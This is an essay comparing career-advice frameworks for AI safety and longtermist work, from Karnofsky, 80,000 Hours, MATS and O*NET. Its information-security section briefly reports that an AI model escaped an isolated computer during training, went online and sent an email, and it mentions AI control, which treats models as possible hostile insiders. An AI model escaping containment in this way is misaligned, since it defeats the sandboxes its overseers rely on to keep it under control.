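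The beginner is in a worse position, because Karnofsky's advice depended on companies everywhere being willing to hire and train junior engineers. His signs of progress are hard to achieve without a first job. Hochstein argued that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. Even people who have jobs may learn less from them. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported getting much more done and working on a wider range of tasks, but some worried about losing the deeper technical competence they would need to supervise the AI. Beginners can at least use agents to build something ambitious alone, which partly tests their judgement about what to build, but this is unlikely to count for as much as a glowing reference from impressive colleagues.

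### Information security

Information security protects information from people who have no right to read or change it. Karnofsky divided the work into research on possible attacks and defences, and practical work inside a company, which involves defining what needs protecting, choosing feasible measures, and keeping them working. He suggested learning it at a major technology company such as Google, and judging progress by general performance, as for software engineers. In 2021 he knew of hardly any effective altruists with advanced careers in the field.

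His argument for including it came largely from Zabel and Muehlhauser, two colleagues at Open Philanthropy. In 2019 they argued that leading AI projects would become targets for increasingly sophisticated attacks, including by states. A thief might deploy a powerful system less cautiously than its developers would have. The threat of theft could also worsen a race between projects and leave too little time for safety work. They saw a similar problem in biology, where a scientist who records weaknesses in pandemic defences in order to fix them may also help an attacker exploit them.

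They also wrote from frustrating experience, as Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees since February 2018, without success. Good candidates had plenty of other offers, with six- to seven-figure pay and large teams to manage. Open Philanthropy's job had less prestige and did not match a recognised profile, and the organisation knew too little about security to assess candidates well. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the solution might be for people already worried about catastrophic risks to train in security, since they would mind these drawbacks less. If they never found a job that served the cause, they would still have a lucrative profession. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following week.

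Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was demand for 3 to 15 such specialists in 2019. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 by 2029, and that it could plausibly exceed 75. The first forecast already seems fairly likely to be correct, since 80,000 Hours now lists 18 organisations where people can do this kind of work, including four of the largest AI companies.

80,000 Hours put information security among its highest-ranked careers in April 2023. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* repeated the concern about the theft of AI models and instructions for making dangerous viruses, and added that people at AI labs often described security jobs as very important but hard to fill. It also cited an official projection that US employment of security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. As in 2019, part of the appeal was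 that people who followed the advice but didn't find a high-impact job would still have skills that employers wanted.

By 2026 the case had broadened. Besides outside attackers, 80,000 Hours worries about the AI itself, which may have wider access to a company's systems than any single employee and can act faster than people can intervene. The field of AI control treats a model as a possible hostile insider and tries to limit the damage it could do. Anthropic's model Mythos has already broken out of an isolated computer during training, got online and sent an email. Security specialists could also help governments check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, for example by tracking advanced chips or verifying what a training run involves. Zabel and Muehlhauser had anticipated some of this when they mentioned cryptography as a way for rival projects to prove things to each other.

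The advice on who should enter security has almost reversed. In 2019 the hope was that people who cared about catastrophic risks would learn security. 80,000 Hours now says the work suits people with security experience much better, because they can learn what they need to know about AI far more easily than an AI specialist can learn security, and it tells them to start applying immediately. One reason is that the need is urgent and a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, takes time to develop. Another may be that the jobs have become more attractive. Zabel and Muehlhauser were trying to fill an odd position at a foundation, whereas frontier AI companies now pay a lot, and even nonprofits can sometimes match what security specialists earn elsewhere. An experienced engineer might protect a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from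 theft, and try to break through the defences to test them.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, saying that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including well-maintained software that people had assumed was secure. The company first gave Mythos to a few partners so they could scan critical infrastructure and fix the flaws. Eight weeks later it released a public version, Fable, but within days the US government, citing national security, forced it to disable the model. Anthropic has since released newer versions. 80,000 Hours called the official response haphazard and took it as a sign that governments need more people who understand AI security.

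AI that finds security flaws may well leave less work for specialists whose main skill is searching ordinary code for familiar kinds of flaw. But each flaw it finds creates work for whoever has to decide how serious it is and repair it without breaking something else. Attackers can use similar models, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Either way, it expects a greater need for skilled defenders, because security teams will face faster and cheaper attacks. Governments and companies also need people who can test how dangerous a new model's hacking abilities are before its release.

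80,000 Hours considers the specialities most short of people to be infrastructure security, hardware and verification, along with the rare combination of deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning. Finding bugs in software is at most a small part of these. Someone who works on hardware may have to design packaging that shows whether anyone has tampered with a chip, and someone who works on infrastructure has to decide what an AI agent should have access to. A newcomer would probably do better to learn one of these specialities than to compete with a model at finding bugs, and 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to develop expertise quickly in one subfield. It also warns that the work may not stay useful for long, because AI changes so fast. Experienced people can probably still fall back on a well-paid job elsewhere in security, but the projection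 that supports this was made in 2023, before these changes.

### Academia

Most of the skills an academic uses appear elsewhere on the list. Professors may do research on longtermist questions, which is the research aptitude, or persuade others in their field to take an idea seriously, which Karnofsky described as a specialised form of communication. They may also advise governments and introduce students to the ideas. Academia adds a position from which to do these things, since officials will listen to a professor partly because of the post, and a professor has students to teach. Few people reach that position without following a fixed series of steps, so it makes more sense to think of academia as a career track than as a skill.

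For the same reason, Karnofsky judged academic careers by the test he used for government careers. He encouraged people to put a lot of weight on traditional success when choosing a field and projects within it, and not to try too hard early on to produce work that bears directly on longtermist goals. Academics can ask their many colleagues, who know well what it takes to advance. Some can also leave for good jobs elsewhere. In AI, for example, impressive early work could lead to a job as a scientist at a private lab even before someone finished their doctorate.

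Karnofsky was sceptical of advanced degrees unless a person was highly confident of wanting a career that required one. One commenter on his post thought a doctorate could leave people practising too narrow a set of skills, especially if they had a poor supervisor or tasks that were too easy. Someone who leaves academia after a doctorate may have built less research aptitude than the degree suggests.

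80,000 Hours points out that market forces do not mainly determine the number of academic jobs, so employment could remain steady even as AI makes each researcher more productive. But it warns that long training has become riskier as the job market changes faster. Its example is eight years of medical school, though the worry also applies to a doctorate followed by several temporary posts. The risk is smaller when the training is itself useful work. For example, a doctoral student who studies AI control at a university group such as Oxford's Witt Lab can contribute to the field within a year or two, even if they never get a permanent post.

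## How do later lists divide the same work?

### 80,000 Hours, from five categories to seven skill sets

80,000 Hours already had its own list when Karnofsky published his. In a post on the EA Forum, it had named the five kinds of career it recommended most often: research in relevant areas, government and policy, work at effective non-profits, applying an unusual strength to a needed niche, and, failing these, earning to give. It expected almost any graduate to find at least one good option among them. It also listed ten much narrower "priority paths", which it considered extremely competitive but capable of doing an especially large amount of good. These included technical AI safety research, grantmaking, expertise on China, and quantitative trading for people who wanted to donate their earnings.

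In the method that went with the categories, readers first chose the two to four problems that seemed most pressing, then worked out what was holding back progress on each and looked for careers that would help. They considered personal fit in the fourth step and estimated impact numerically in the fifth.

80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2021) still grouped careers under the same five headings. But when a reader asked about Karnofsky's post that year, a staff member there replied that the five categories were "too high-level" and that the priority paths often overshadowed them. A category like "Government and policy" covers too many jobs to tell a student what to practise, while a priority path like "China specialist" is specific enough to be useful but rules out nearly everyone. The staff member thought Karnofsky's aptitudes overlapped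 a fair amount with the categories in practice. They liked that his list was more specific and came with advice on testing one's fit, and could imagine adapting some of it.

80,000 Hours put up its first profiles of individual skills in September 2023, and Hilton (2024), in *80,000 Hours' new series on building skills*, announced the whole series the following February. The decision to focus on skills came partly from discussions with Karnofsky and from his post, with which 80,000 Hours broadly agreed. It also thought that many of its readers were trying to have an impact right away and neglecting career capital. The new list had eight "skill sets":

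- Politics and policy
- Building organisations, which now includes entrepreneurship
- Research
- Communication
- Software and technology
- Knowing a rising country such as China well enough to help governments coordinate
- Engineering, in the sense of getting helpful technology built and used sooner
- Specialist knowledge of a pressing problem, sometimes in a niche such as vaccinology or AI hardware

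The first five are close to entries on Karnofsky's list. Earning to give has gone, presumably because donating is not a skill.

Fit also moved up from fourth place to first. In November 2024, 80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference*, the page that holds the list, advised choosing "primarily" by which skill a person could be best at. The reasoning is much like Karnofsky's. Each skill set is so broad, and has so many uses once a person has specialised, that the skill sets probably differ little in usefulness, while how good a given person could become at each probably varies a lot.

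By August 2026, 80,000 Hours had cut the list to seven by dropping engineering, without giving a reason. It had also removed the word "primarily", and now recommends choosing by fit "as well as what's most likely to be useful in future". Further down the same page, it still tells readers to pick by fit and calls the differences in usefulness relatively minor. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because a reader who thinks the differences are minor has little reason to spend time forecasting them.

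The most likely reason for the new wording is AI. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours looks for skills that are valuable today and meet at least two of four other criteria: they are hard to automate with AI, they are needed to develop and use AI, they produce something people would want much more of if it were cheaper, or other people cannot learn them quickly. For instance, people who can decide which problems to give to AI systems become more valuable as AI improves, while bespoke tailors do not, even though their work is hard to automate.

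80,000 Hours applies these tests and produces a different list. Four skills are broad enough to use almost anywhere: leadership and management, operations management, policy and politics, and communications. The five specialised skills are machine-learning research and engineering, AI governance and strategy, information security, expertise in an emerging power, and expertise in AI hardware. The list has no entry for research in general, and it includes software engineering only in the form used for machine learning. Engineering is in a secondary group, and its main use there is pandemic prevention.

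Another chapter of the same guide, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, keeps a list of five ways to contribute: earning to give, communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and building organisations. The previous edition, *Which jobs help people the most?*, advised readers to think of each as a valuable skill set, which blurs the distinction between a skill and a way of contributing. A reader in 2026 can therefore find three different lists from the same adviser. They answer different questions (how to contribute, what to learn, and what AI will make more valuable), but a security engineer's work appears on only one of them.

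### Karnofsky's jobs of 2023

In February 2023 Karnofsky published another list on his blog, Cold Takes, this time sorting the work by job. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* named eight kinds of role and what each required. It was written for readers who already believed that AI could make this century the most important in history. They had settled on a cause, so they had less need of a framework meant to work across several.

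Research and engineering on AI safety required technical ability, but not necessarily a background in AI. Karnofsky had seen people move from fields such as physics and succeed extremely quickly. Information security required either expertise or a willingness to start in a junior job, probably outside AI. He thought it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in AI alignment research, and he considered security the easier path because newcomers can learn from a large existing profession. He disagreed with the view that AI companies could solve their main security problems just by hiring from that profession. 80,000 Hours has since moved somewhat towards that view, and is now most hopeful about people with security experience.

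Forecasting was the third role that called for a particular ability. It required a strong record of predictions, which people could build part-time on public forecasting sites.

Karnofsky described four other roles as suitable for generalists, apparently meaning people without a technical speciality:

- Other jobs at AI companies, which had "major pros and cons".
- Jobs in government and at think tanks that advise it, where it would probably take a long time to have an impact.
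- Jobs in politics, such as campaigning or analysing polls, for people with a clear view of which politicians to help.
- "Meta" careers, which involve helping other people learn about the issues, develop skills and find useful jobs.

The eighth role covered projects that barely existed yet, such as writing safety standards for AI companies, checking whether companies met them, or teaching prospective board members about the risks. These would offer little or no mentorship, and Karnofsky thought they made sense only for people who instantly recognised themselves in the description.

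Sorting by job let Karnofsky ask whether working at an AI company is harmful, a question that would not have fit easily into the 2021 list. A recruiter uses much the same skills at a charity and at an AI company, but some people think that anyone who helps an AI company grow is doing harm, because dangerous systems will arrive before the world is ready. Karnofsky called this view pretty reasonable. He thought a person might still take such a job because they expected that company to handle powerful AI more carefully than its rivals, but he generally advised against taking one mainly to influence the company from inside.

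Several of the 2021 aptitudes have no row of their own in the new table. Karnofsky treated spreading important ideas mostly as something people could do whatever their job, and universities as just one of several places to do research. But he still thought it was bad to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit, and better, if necessary, to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great fit. He also expected the table to change a lot from year to year.

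Karnofsky's next list, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024), was even more concrete. It pointed readers to specific employers with vacancies: the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), three fellowship programmes that lead into US policy jobs, three large AI companies, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Apart from METR, which he advised, he chose mostly organisations with a strong focus on AI and at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, through his wife.

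Over three years, as more jobs appeared, he went from listing aptitudes to listing roles and then vacancies. The aptitudes still mattered. In the 2024 post he called software engineering especially valuable, said it need not be specific to AI, and expected project management and research to be good preparation for the less technical openings. Someone who had followed the 2021 advice at an ordinary technology company would have been well placed for these jobs.

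### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS had a more practical reason for sorting people, since it has to decide whom to train. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others in AI safety for 30 minutes to two hours each, and kept them all anonymous. That May, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues published the results. They investigated a common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders and found it only partly true. It held mostly at mid-sized organisations, and even there employers often cared more about people skills than grand insights.

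A later list divides people in technical AI safety into three profiles. One of them, the Connector, is a strong conceptual thinker who links theoretical arguments about AI to experiments that researchers can run now. Most Connectors can run experiments themselves, but they use their own theories to decide which ones matter. They usually take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb many competing ways of thinking about the problem.

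An Iterator is a strong experimenter who gets results quickly, learns from them and moves on to the next test. Iterators may start on a project because they have heard it is useful, and become more discerning later. An Amplifier knows enough of the technical work to be useful as a researcher, but is best at managing people and projects or communicating. Amplifiers rarely come up with new research ideas, and contribute mostly by helping everyone around them get more done. MATS considers its own staff and most people in field-building to be Amplifiers.

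Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the study, gave Buck Shlegeris as an example of a Connector in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Shlegeris is known for AI control. Once someone has set out an approach like that, Iterators can spend years testing its methods on real models, and a team that does this will soon need an Amplifier to run it. Yams and colleagues acknowledged that few people fit only one profile, and they often couldn't classify experienced researchers neatly.

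The interviewees' preferences depended on where they worked:

- **Safety teams at the largest AI companies** wanted Iterators first and Amplifiers second. They had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments.
- **Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff** wanted Iterators first and machine-learning engineers second. Most had grown up around one Connector's ideas and did not need another.
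- **Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff** put Amplifiers ahead of Iterators, because the founders could no longer manage everyone.
- **Funders of independent researchers** preferred Iterators to Connectors. They wanted more proposals on a few promising lines of work and fewer speculative new ones.

Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Academics study many kinds of AI besides the language models that companies build, so they have more use for someone who can relate the latest models to older ideas.

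These rankings partly reflect how many people of each type are wanted, so they don't show how much each person contributes. In a reply to readers, the first author said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, objected that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The author saw no conflict, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need managers most urgently and still need far fewer of them than Iterators.

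Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few organisations wanted to hire one without a strong record. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" who lacked very good ideas. Programmes also struggle to identify promising Connectors early, and most interviewees thought the only reliable way was for several experts to talk with them at length, usually over weeks. Iterators are easier to spot because they have usually already done well in another technical field and have papers or code to show for it. Amplifiers can learn most of what they need in ordinary jobs, much as Karnofsky had said of people who run organisations.

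MATS concluded that it should select mainly Iterators, avoid turning away Amplifiers, and give Connectors time to develop without judging them by their early output. A ten-week programme is likely to favour the people it can identify and place most easily, but the field might still gain more in the long run from one excellent Connector.

### What changed by late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work in running experiments.

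If a machine can run in a day the experiments that used to take an Iterator a month, knowing which experiments are worth running becomes the scarce skill. MATS calls this "research taste", which includes choosing a promising direction, keeping a project to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. However, MATS also changed its definition of a Connector, from someone who links theory to experiment in the 2024 version to someone who creates entirely new research paradigms in the update. Some of the expected demand may be for experimenters with excellent judgement, whom the original definition would have counted as Iterators.

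The interviewees also thought AI tools would raise the standard for human contributors. Some teams at leading AI companies said they worked completely differently than they had three years earlier, and were moving towards agents that build whole features alone. Experienced engineers get far more out of these agents because they can recognize poorly designed code and say what to fix. Junior engineers often accept what the agent produces, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

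Juniors' second problem, which is unrelated to AI tools, is a shortage of the supervision they need to become senior. The field has few senior researchers, and each can supervise only so many people well, so even organisations with money to spend look for recruits who need little supervision. These organisations rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, because hiring the wrong person would do them too much harm. Newcomers also have little chance of working on the safety features of finished products at the large AI companies, which tend to fill those jobs with engineers who already know their systems.

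Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported on an 80,000 Hours survey of people running AI safety organisations. Several respondents said that for jobs other than technical research, a talented applicant, or one with one to three years' relevant experience, might need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI. The hardest people to find included good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. MATS would count chiefs of staff as Amplifiers if they knew something of the research, but its three profiles have no obvious place for people with policy experience.

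One reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report had held up. John Teichman, who wrote the update, replied that nobody had specifically assessed this. His impression was that the three profiles were still sound but that the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly hoped for a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least an Iterator with extreme research taste. He called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

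The 2024 study left little to check, because it mostly recorded what employers wanted at the time, and yams and colleagues had said that interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. The forecast about Connectors is more definite, and by the end of 2027 it should be clear whether organisations are hiring more of them.

Kidd, by contrast, predicted in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after profile within a year or two, because AI is lowering the technical skill needed to contribute, which leaves management and people skills as the bottleneck. He said that hardly anyone hires Connectors, since the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organisations. Both forecasts could be right if Connectors become more valuable but employers need only a handful of them. Under both forecasts, an Iterator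 whose main strength is running other people's experiments quickly is in the weakest position, even though most vacancies today are for Iterators.

### The lists side by side

The table matches Karnofsky's nine aptitudes to the seven skill sets that 80,000 Hours now uses, the jobs in his 2023 table, and the MATS profiles. Some matches are approximate. In particular, the second column puts community building under communication, as the 2026 career guide does.

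| Aptitude, 2021 | Skill set, 2026 | Job, 2023 | MATS profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | Organisation-building | Other jobs at AI companies | Amplifier, with some technical knowledge |
| Political and bureaucratic | Policy and political skills | Split: government and think tanks; politics | Blank |
| Research on longtermist topics | Research | Split: AI safety research; forecasting; low-guidance projects | Split: Connector; Iterator |
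| Communicator | Communicating ideas | Blank, apart from some think tank work | Merged into Amplifier |
| Entrepreneur | Merged into organisation-building | Merged into low-guidance projects | Blank |
| Community building | Merged into communicating ideas | "Meta" careers | Merged into Amplifier |
| Software engineering | Software and tech skills | Merged with AI safety research | Partly merged into Iterator |
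| Information security | Blank | Information security | Blank |
| Academia | Merged into research | Merged with AI safety research | Blank |

The research category changes most from list to list. In 2021 Karnofsky separated broad strategic questions from experiments on AI models, which he put mostly under software. Two years later he grouped alignment researchers and engineers together, noting that the line between them can be fuzzy, and left most of the broad strategic thinking to people who need very little guidance. MATS divides researchers by how they work, so a fast coder and a patient theorist who study the same question get different advice. MATS can place some types of researcher easily but struggles to place others at all, so someone who learns that they have "research aptitude" still doesn't know how easy they would be to place.

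The lists also disagree about whether founding an organisation is a separate ability. Karnofsky gave it its own entry in 2021, while 80,000 Hours groups it with management and fundraising as an organisation-building skill. MATS has no founder profile. According to yams and colleagues, most small AI safety organisations form around a Connector's ideas, yet they also say the field needs Amplifiers to found new ones. They deliberately said little about what founders need, because that depends on broader questions of strategy. This is a little odd, given that Kidd, who managed the study, later complained that the field undervalues founders. The disagreement between the lists affects how people prepare, since a would-be founder who follows 80,000 Hours will practise running things, while one who wants to be a Connector will spend years developing ideas.

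Third, the lists treat specialised knowledge differently. Karnofsky wanted aptitudes to carry over between causes, and information security is the only one of his nine that is mostly a technical speciality. 80,000 Hours ranks information security very highly as a career but has no skill set for it. It does have skill sets for knowledge of an emerging power and for expertise in a pressing problem. Employers seem to want this kind of knowledge. Barnes listed Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI among the people whom AI safety organisations found hardest to hire, along with chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, though citizenship itself is not an aptitude.

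## How were the categories derived?

Karnofsky derived the 2021 list from experience and cited no data set, survey or formal classification of occupations. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published that summer, Wiblin said the post drew on about 14 years in which Karnofsky had thought about how to have a large impact and watched the careers of people around him go well or badly. 80,000 Hours and MATS also relied heavily on judgement, although MATS interviewed employers as well. Psychologists who study occupations use more formal methods, but their categories also involve judgement.

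### Karnofsky's examples and his filter

The examples in the post suggest where the categories came from. Karnofsky named real people for most of the aptitudes, and many of them worked at Open Philanthropy, at other effective altruist organisations or at AI labs. His example for organisation building was Open Philanthropy's director of operations, and for entrepreneurs he included himself, as a co-founder of GiveWell. He chose people who focused mostly on one aptitude. This makes the categories easier to grasp but makes careers look tidier than they are, because someone who split their time between three kinds of work would have been a poor example.

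The people he named had also succeeded, or seemed to be on their way. He had presumably seen others try the same work and give up, but he did not describe them, so readers cannot tell how the two groups differed.

Information security is an exception, because Karnofsky had nobody to name as an example. He based that entry on Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast of demand rather than on careers he had watched. He also knew some kinds of work much better than others. He wrote about research "at some length because I know it fairly well", but for software and security he referred readers to the test for organisation building.

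In the post, Karnofsky required each aptitude to have relatively high potential to contribute directly to longtermist goals. He gave a second condition only in the comments, after a reader tentatively suggested adding an aptitude for negotiation and handling conflicting interests. Karnofsky liked the idea, but replied that he had mostly tried to list aptitudes that people can try early, stay with if things go well, and "pretty reliably build careers" around, whether or not those careers serve longtermist goals directly. He thought negotiation might be more of a "secondary" aptitude, which people often develop as they rise in an organisation or a government.

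This filter explains much about the list. Software engineering passes easily because companies everywhere hired beginners in 2021. Serving on an AI company's board would fail, however important it is, because nobody starts a career there. Karnofsky said in the interview that these companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many such people had spent most of their careers outside AI. A reader who sees only the post could easily assume that work missing from the list matters little, when it may just be a poor place to start.

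Karnofsky did not apply the filter strictly, as the word "mostly" implies. Anyone can try research in their spare time, but he considered it one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, so people probably cannot reliably build careers on it. Founding an organisation fits the filter even less well, since he advised most people without a strong vision not to try it yet.

He expected to have missed things. Asked by another reader why he had written only for longtermists, he said it was partly because a list for all of effective altruism would have been harder to make without noticeable omissions. He seems to have thought of the categories mainly as aids to conversation. On his occasional calls with people choosing jobs, he asked what they had been good at and enjoyed, and whether the daily work in each job would resemble it. He said he often ended up giving people permission to do what they already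 wanted to do.

### Editors and interviewers

80,000 Hours chose its skill sets in much the same way. It describes them as the skills its staff think are likely to be useful, and calls the list "nowhere near comprehensive". It left out some useful skills for lack of space and others because they are less common among its readers, so the list partly reflects who reads the website. Because Karnofsky's post helped to inspire the list, as Hilton acknowledged, the resemblance between the two lists is only weak evidence that either is right.

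80,000 Hours had earlier tried to rank skills using data. Its *Which skills make you most employable?* (2016) correlated 35 transferable skills with salaries, rated how easy each was to learn, and combined the skills into 11 categories. "Learning how to learn and personal productivity" ranked first, followed by persuasion and negotiation. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to put much weight on this analysis and later replaced it with a more elaborate one.

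*These skills make you most employable*, from 80,000 Hours, ranks 35 skills using US government ratings of how important each one is in more than 600 jobs. Staff worked on the analysis with a data scientist, Tee Ponsukcharoen. A skill scored well if it was important in jobs that were satisfying, well paid, numerous and unlikely to be automated. On a scale from 0 to 1, judgement and decision-making scored 1, critical thinking 0.99, time management 0.95, programming 0.51 and equipment maintenance 0. The ranking is now out of date because its automation figures came from a 2013 forecast.

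The exercise still shows that a list made from data can be hard to use. The ratings show which skills go with desirable jobs, but not whether learning a skill helps anyone get such a job. Judgement ranked first largely because senior jobs require it. 80,000 Hours pointed out that people may find it hard to improve their judgement, and even harder to prove the improvement to an employer. It concluded, with little confidence, that technical skills might still be among the best to learn despite their poor scores. Judgement is also not a line of work in which a student can look for a first job, as programming and communications are. Karnofsky addresses this problem by filtering for work that a person can start early.

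Yams and colleagues introduced Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers as a framing they had found useful for "the complex network of skills" in AI safety research. They acknowledged earlier schemes, including one that divided researchers into theorists, experimentalists and distillers, and another that divided them into research leads and contributors. The 31 interviews MATS conducted in 2024 are good evidence that employers wanted more fast experimenters, but much weaker evidence that researchers come in three types, because another team could have described the same employers' needs with one of the older schemes.

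### How occupational psychologists build categories

The main American system for describing work is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors and which profiles about 900 occupations. It replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose final edition described more than 12,000 job titles. Analysts for the dictionary visited workplaces, watched people at work and interviewed them.

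O*NET collects the same kinds of information about every occupation so that users can compare them. People who do the job rate the knowledge it requires, while trained analysts rate the abilities and skills. In an example from O*NET's (2026) data dictionary, eight analysts rated the skills of farm equipment mechanics. All eight gave negotiation an importance of 2 out of 5. They disagreed slightly about active listening, which averaged 3.12. The database records the number of raters and the margin of error for each figure, so users can see how precise it is. The methods are changing. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* reports that a recent release used both AI and experts to update the personality-related requirements of 891 occupations.

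Psychologists based the ability categories used to rate jobs on test results, mainly through a statistical method called factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests are correlated. For example, people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a reading test, but these scores are a poor guide to how quickly they can fit pegs into a board. The psychologists then look for a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that would account for the whole pattern of correlations.

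In the simplest case there is a single factor, and each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and reading 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56. One factor is enough if predictions like this match the actual correlations; otherwise, the researchers add another. They name each factor after the tests that load most heavily on it, so they might call a factor behind vocabulary and reading "verbal ability".

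In the 1940s, the US government used this approach to develop its General Aptitude Test Battery, which measured nine aptitudes: four cognitive ones, two kinds of perceptual speed and three kinds of physical coordination. Analysts for the *Dictionary* then rated how much of each aptitude a job required. O*NET now has 52 narrow abilities, which fit into 15 broader ones and then into four groups. These numbers are partly a matter of choice. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), a chapter in an official review of O*NET, notes that earlier researchers had sorted abilities into two groups, four, eight or more.

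O*NET also describes each occupation by the interests it suits, using six types from the psychologist John Holland:

- Realistic, for practical and hands-on work
- Investigative, for research and analysis
- Artistic, for creative work
- Social, for helping and teaching
- Enterprising, for leading and persuading
- Conventional, for orderly work with records and procedures

An occupation, like a person, can score highly on several of Holland's types. The types describe what people like doing, and someone may love research without being good at it. Karnofsky also separated enjoyment from aptitude. His list contains only aptitudes, and he covers enjoyment in his separate advice on choosing among them, because people are more likely to stick with work they like. Holland's types are supported by far more evidence than any list of aptitudes for longtermists. The National Research Council cited more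 than three decades of research and considered the types' validity "not really in doubt".

The review was much more critical of O*NET's list of skills, the part of the system closest to Karnofsky's aptitudes. The developers had not defined "skill" clearly. They grouped the skills using a theory that they called the most widely accepted model of behaviour at work, but the reviewers knew of no evidence for this claim. The developers inferred 12 technical skills from 48 job analyses that they did not identify, and six "systems" skills had apparently not been named in earlier research. So even a large government project depended on its staff's judgement when it moved from abilities to skills. The skills that 80,000 Hours scored to two decimal places came from O*NET's list.

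The US Bureau of Labor Statistics later made a more careful attempt, for its employment projections for 2023 to 2033. Its staff first sorted detailed O*NET items into 15 categories by their own judgement. They then used factor analysis to check whether each category captured one underlying concept, and in three cases found two distinct groups of items. They also asked career counsellors and members of the public to sort cards naming detailed skills into the categories. The final version has 17 categories covering 104 items. But the staff had settled on a range of 15 to 20 categories because they thought this would give enough detail without overburdening users. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours had to make the same kind of editorial decision.

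### Two meanings of "aptitude"

Psychologists generally use "aptitude" to mean a capacity to learn or do something, which a person may have before any training. According to the National Academies, O*NET separates enduring characteristics, which may affect how easily people acquire skills, from attributes that people develop through experience and education. Karnofsky's aptitudes mostly belong in the second group and closely resemble what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls skills, which are general capacities that people develop over time, apply in their work, and can use in many occupations.

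A new graduate who has never managed anyone might therefore have a lot of aptitude for management in the psychologists' sense and almost none in Karnofsky's. Someone who reads his list with the usual meaning in mind may look for talents they already have and rule out work they have never tried, but Karnofsky wanted people to find out what they are good at by trying it.

His advice still depends on aptitude in the psychologists' sense, because he wanted people to find out how promising they were as well as improve. Promotions and good references reflect both natural capacity and practice. A beginner's speed of improvement is probably better evidence of capacity than their current level, since people start with different amounts of practice. 80,000 Hours avoids some of the confusion by using "skill" for what a person learns and "personal fit" for whether they can learn it quickly, stick with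 it and have a chance of excelling.

### Is the 2021 list a good classification?

The usual standards for a classification are that it divides its subject by a single principle, that its categories do not overlap, and that together they cover the whole subject. Karnofsky's list meets none of them, though some of these failures matter much more than others.

The list categorises work in several different ways. Research, communication and community building are types of task. Political and bureaucratic work and academia are each tied to a type of institution. Software engineering and information security are professions. Entrepreneurs are defined by the stage of an organisation's life in which they take part. Karnofsky also filters by career stage, leaving out abilities that people mostly develop later. A list divided only by task would have no entry for academia, and would instead classify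 professors by whether they mainly researched, taught or advised governments.

Mixing the principles makes overlap almost inevitable, and Karnofsky acknowledged that academic work could overlap with research. But some overlap is normal in this kind of classification. The National Research Council noted that biologists can often separate groups of organisms by clear physical differences, but that the boundaries between groups of occupational characteristics are always blurred. O*NET addresses this partly by scoring each occupation on every ability and skill, so nobody has to decide whether a job is mainly about writing or mathematics. Karnofsky gave each aptitude a separate entry and added a heading for hybrids.

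He also included a heading for "Other aptitudes", so the list formally covers every aptitude. The US classification of occupations similarly has residual categories, usually with "all other" in their titles, for jobs that fit nowhere else. O*NET collects no data on these, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates their skill scores from similar occupations. Those estimates are rough, but people whose strength falls under "Other aptitudes" get less guidance, with no examples, no suggestions for trying it and no way of judging progress.

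Karnofsky told Wiblin that much of the point of the list was to help people guess what they could be great at and start learning "whether it was a good guess". A defender of the list can reply that he was therefore not trying to partition the labour market, and that the list can serve its purpose even if its entries overlap. A person who recognises their strengths under both research and communication has lost nothing, and may have found a useful combination. This seems a good reply to the complaint about overlap, but it does not answer every objection to the list.

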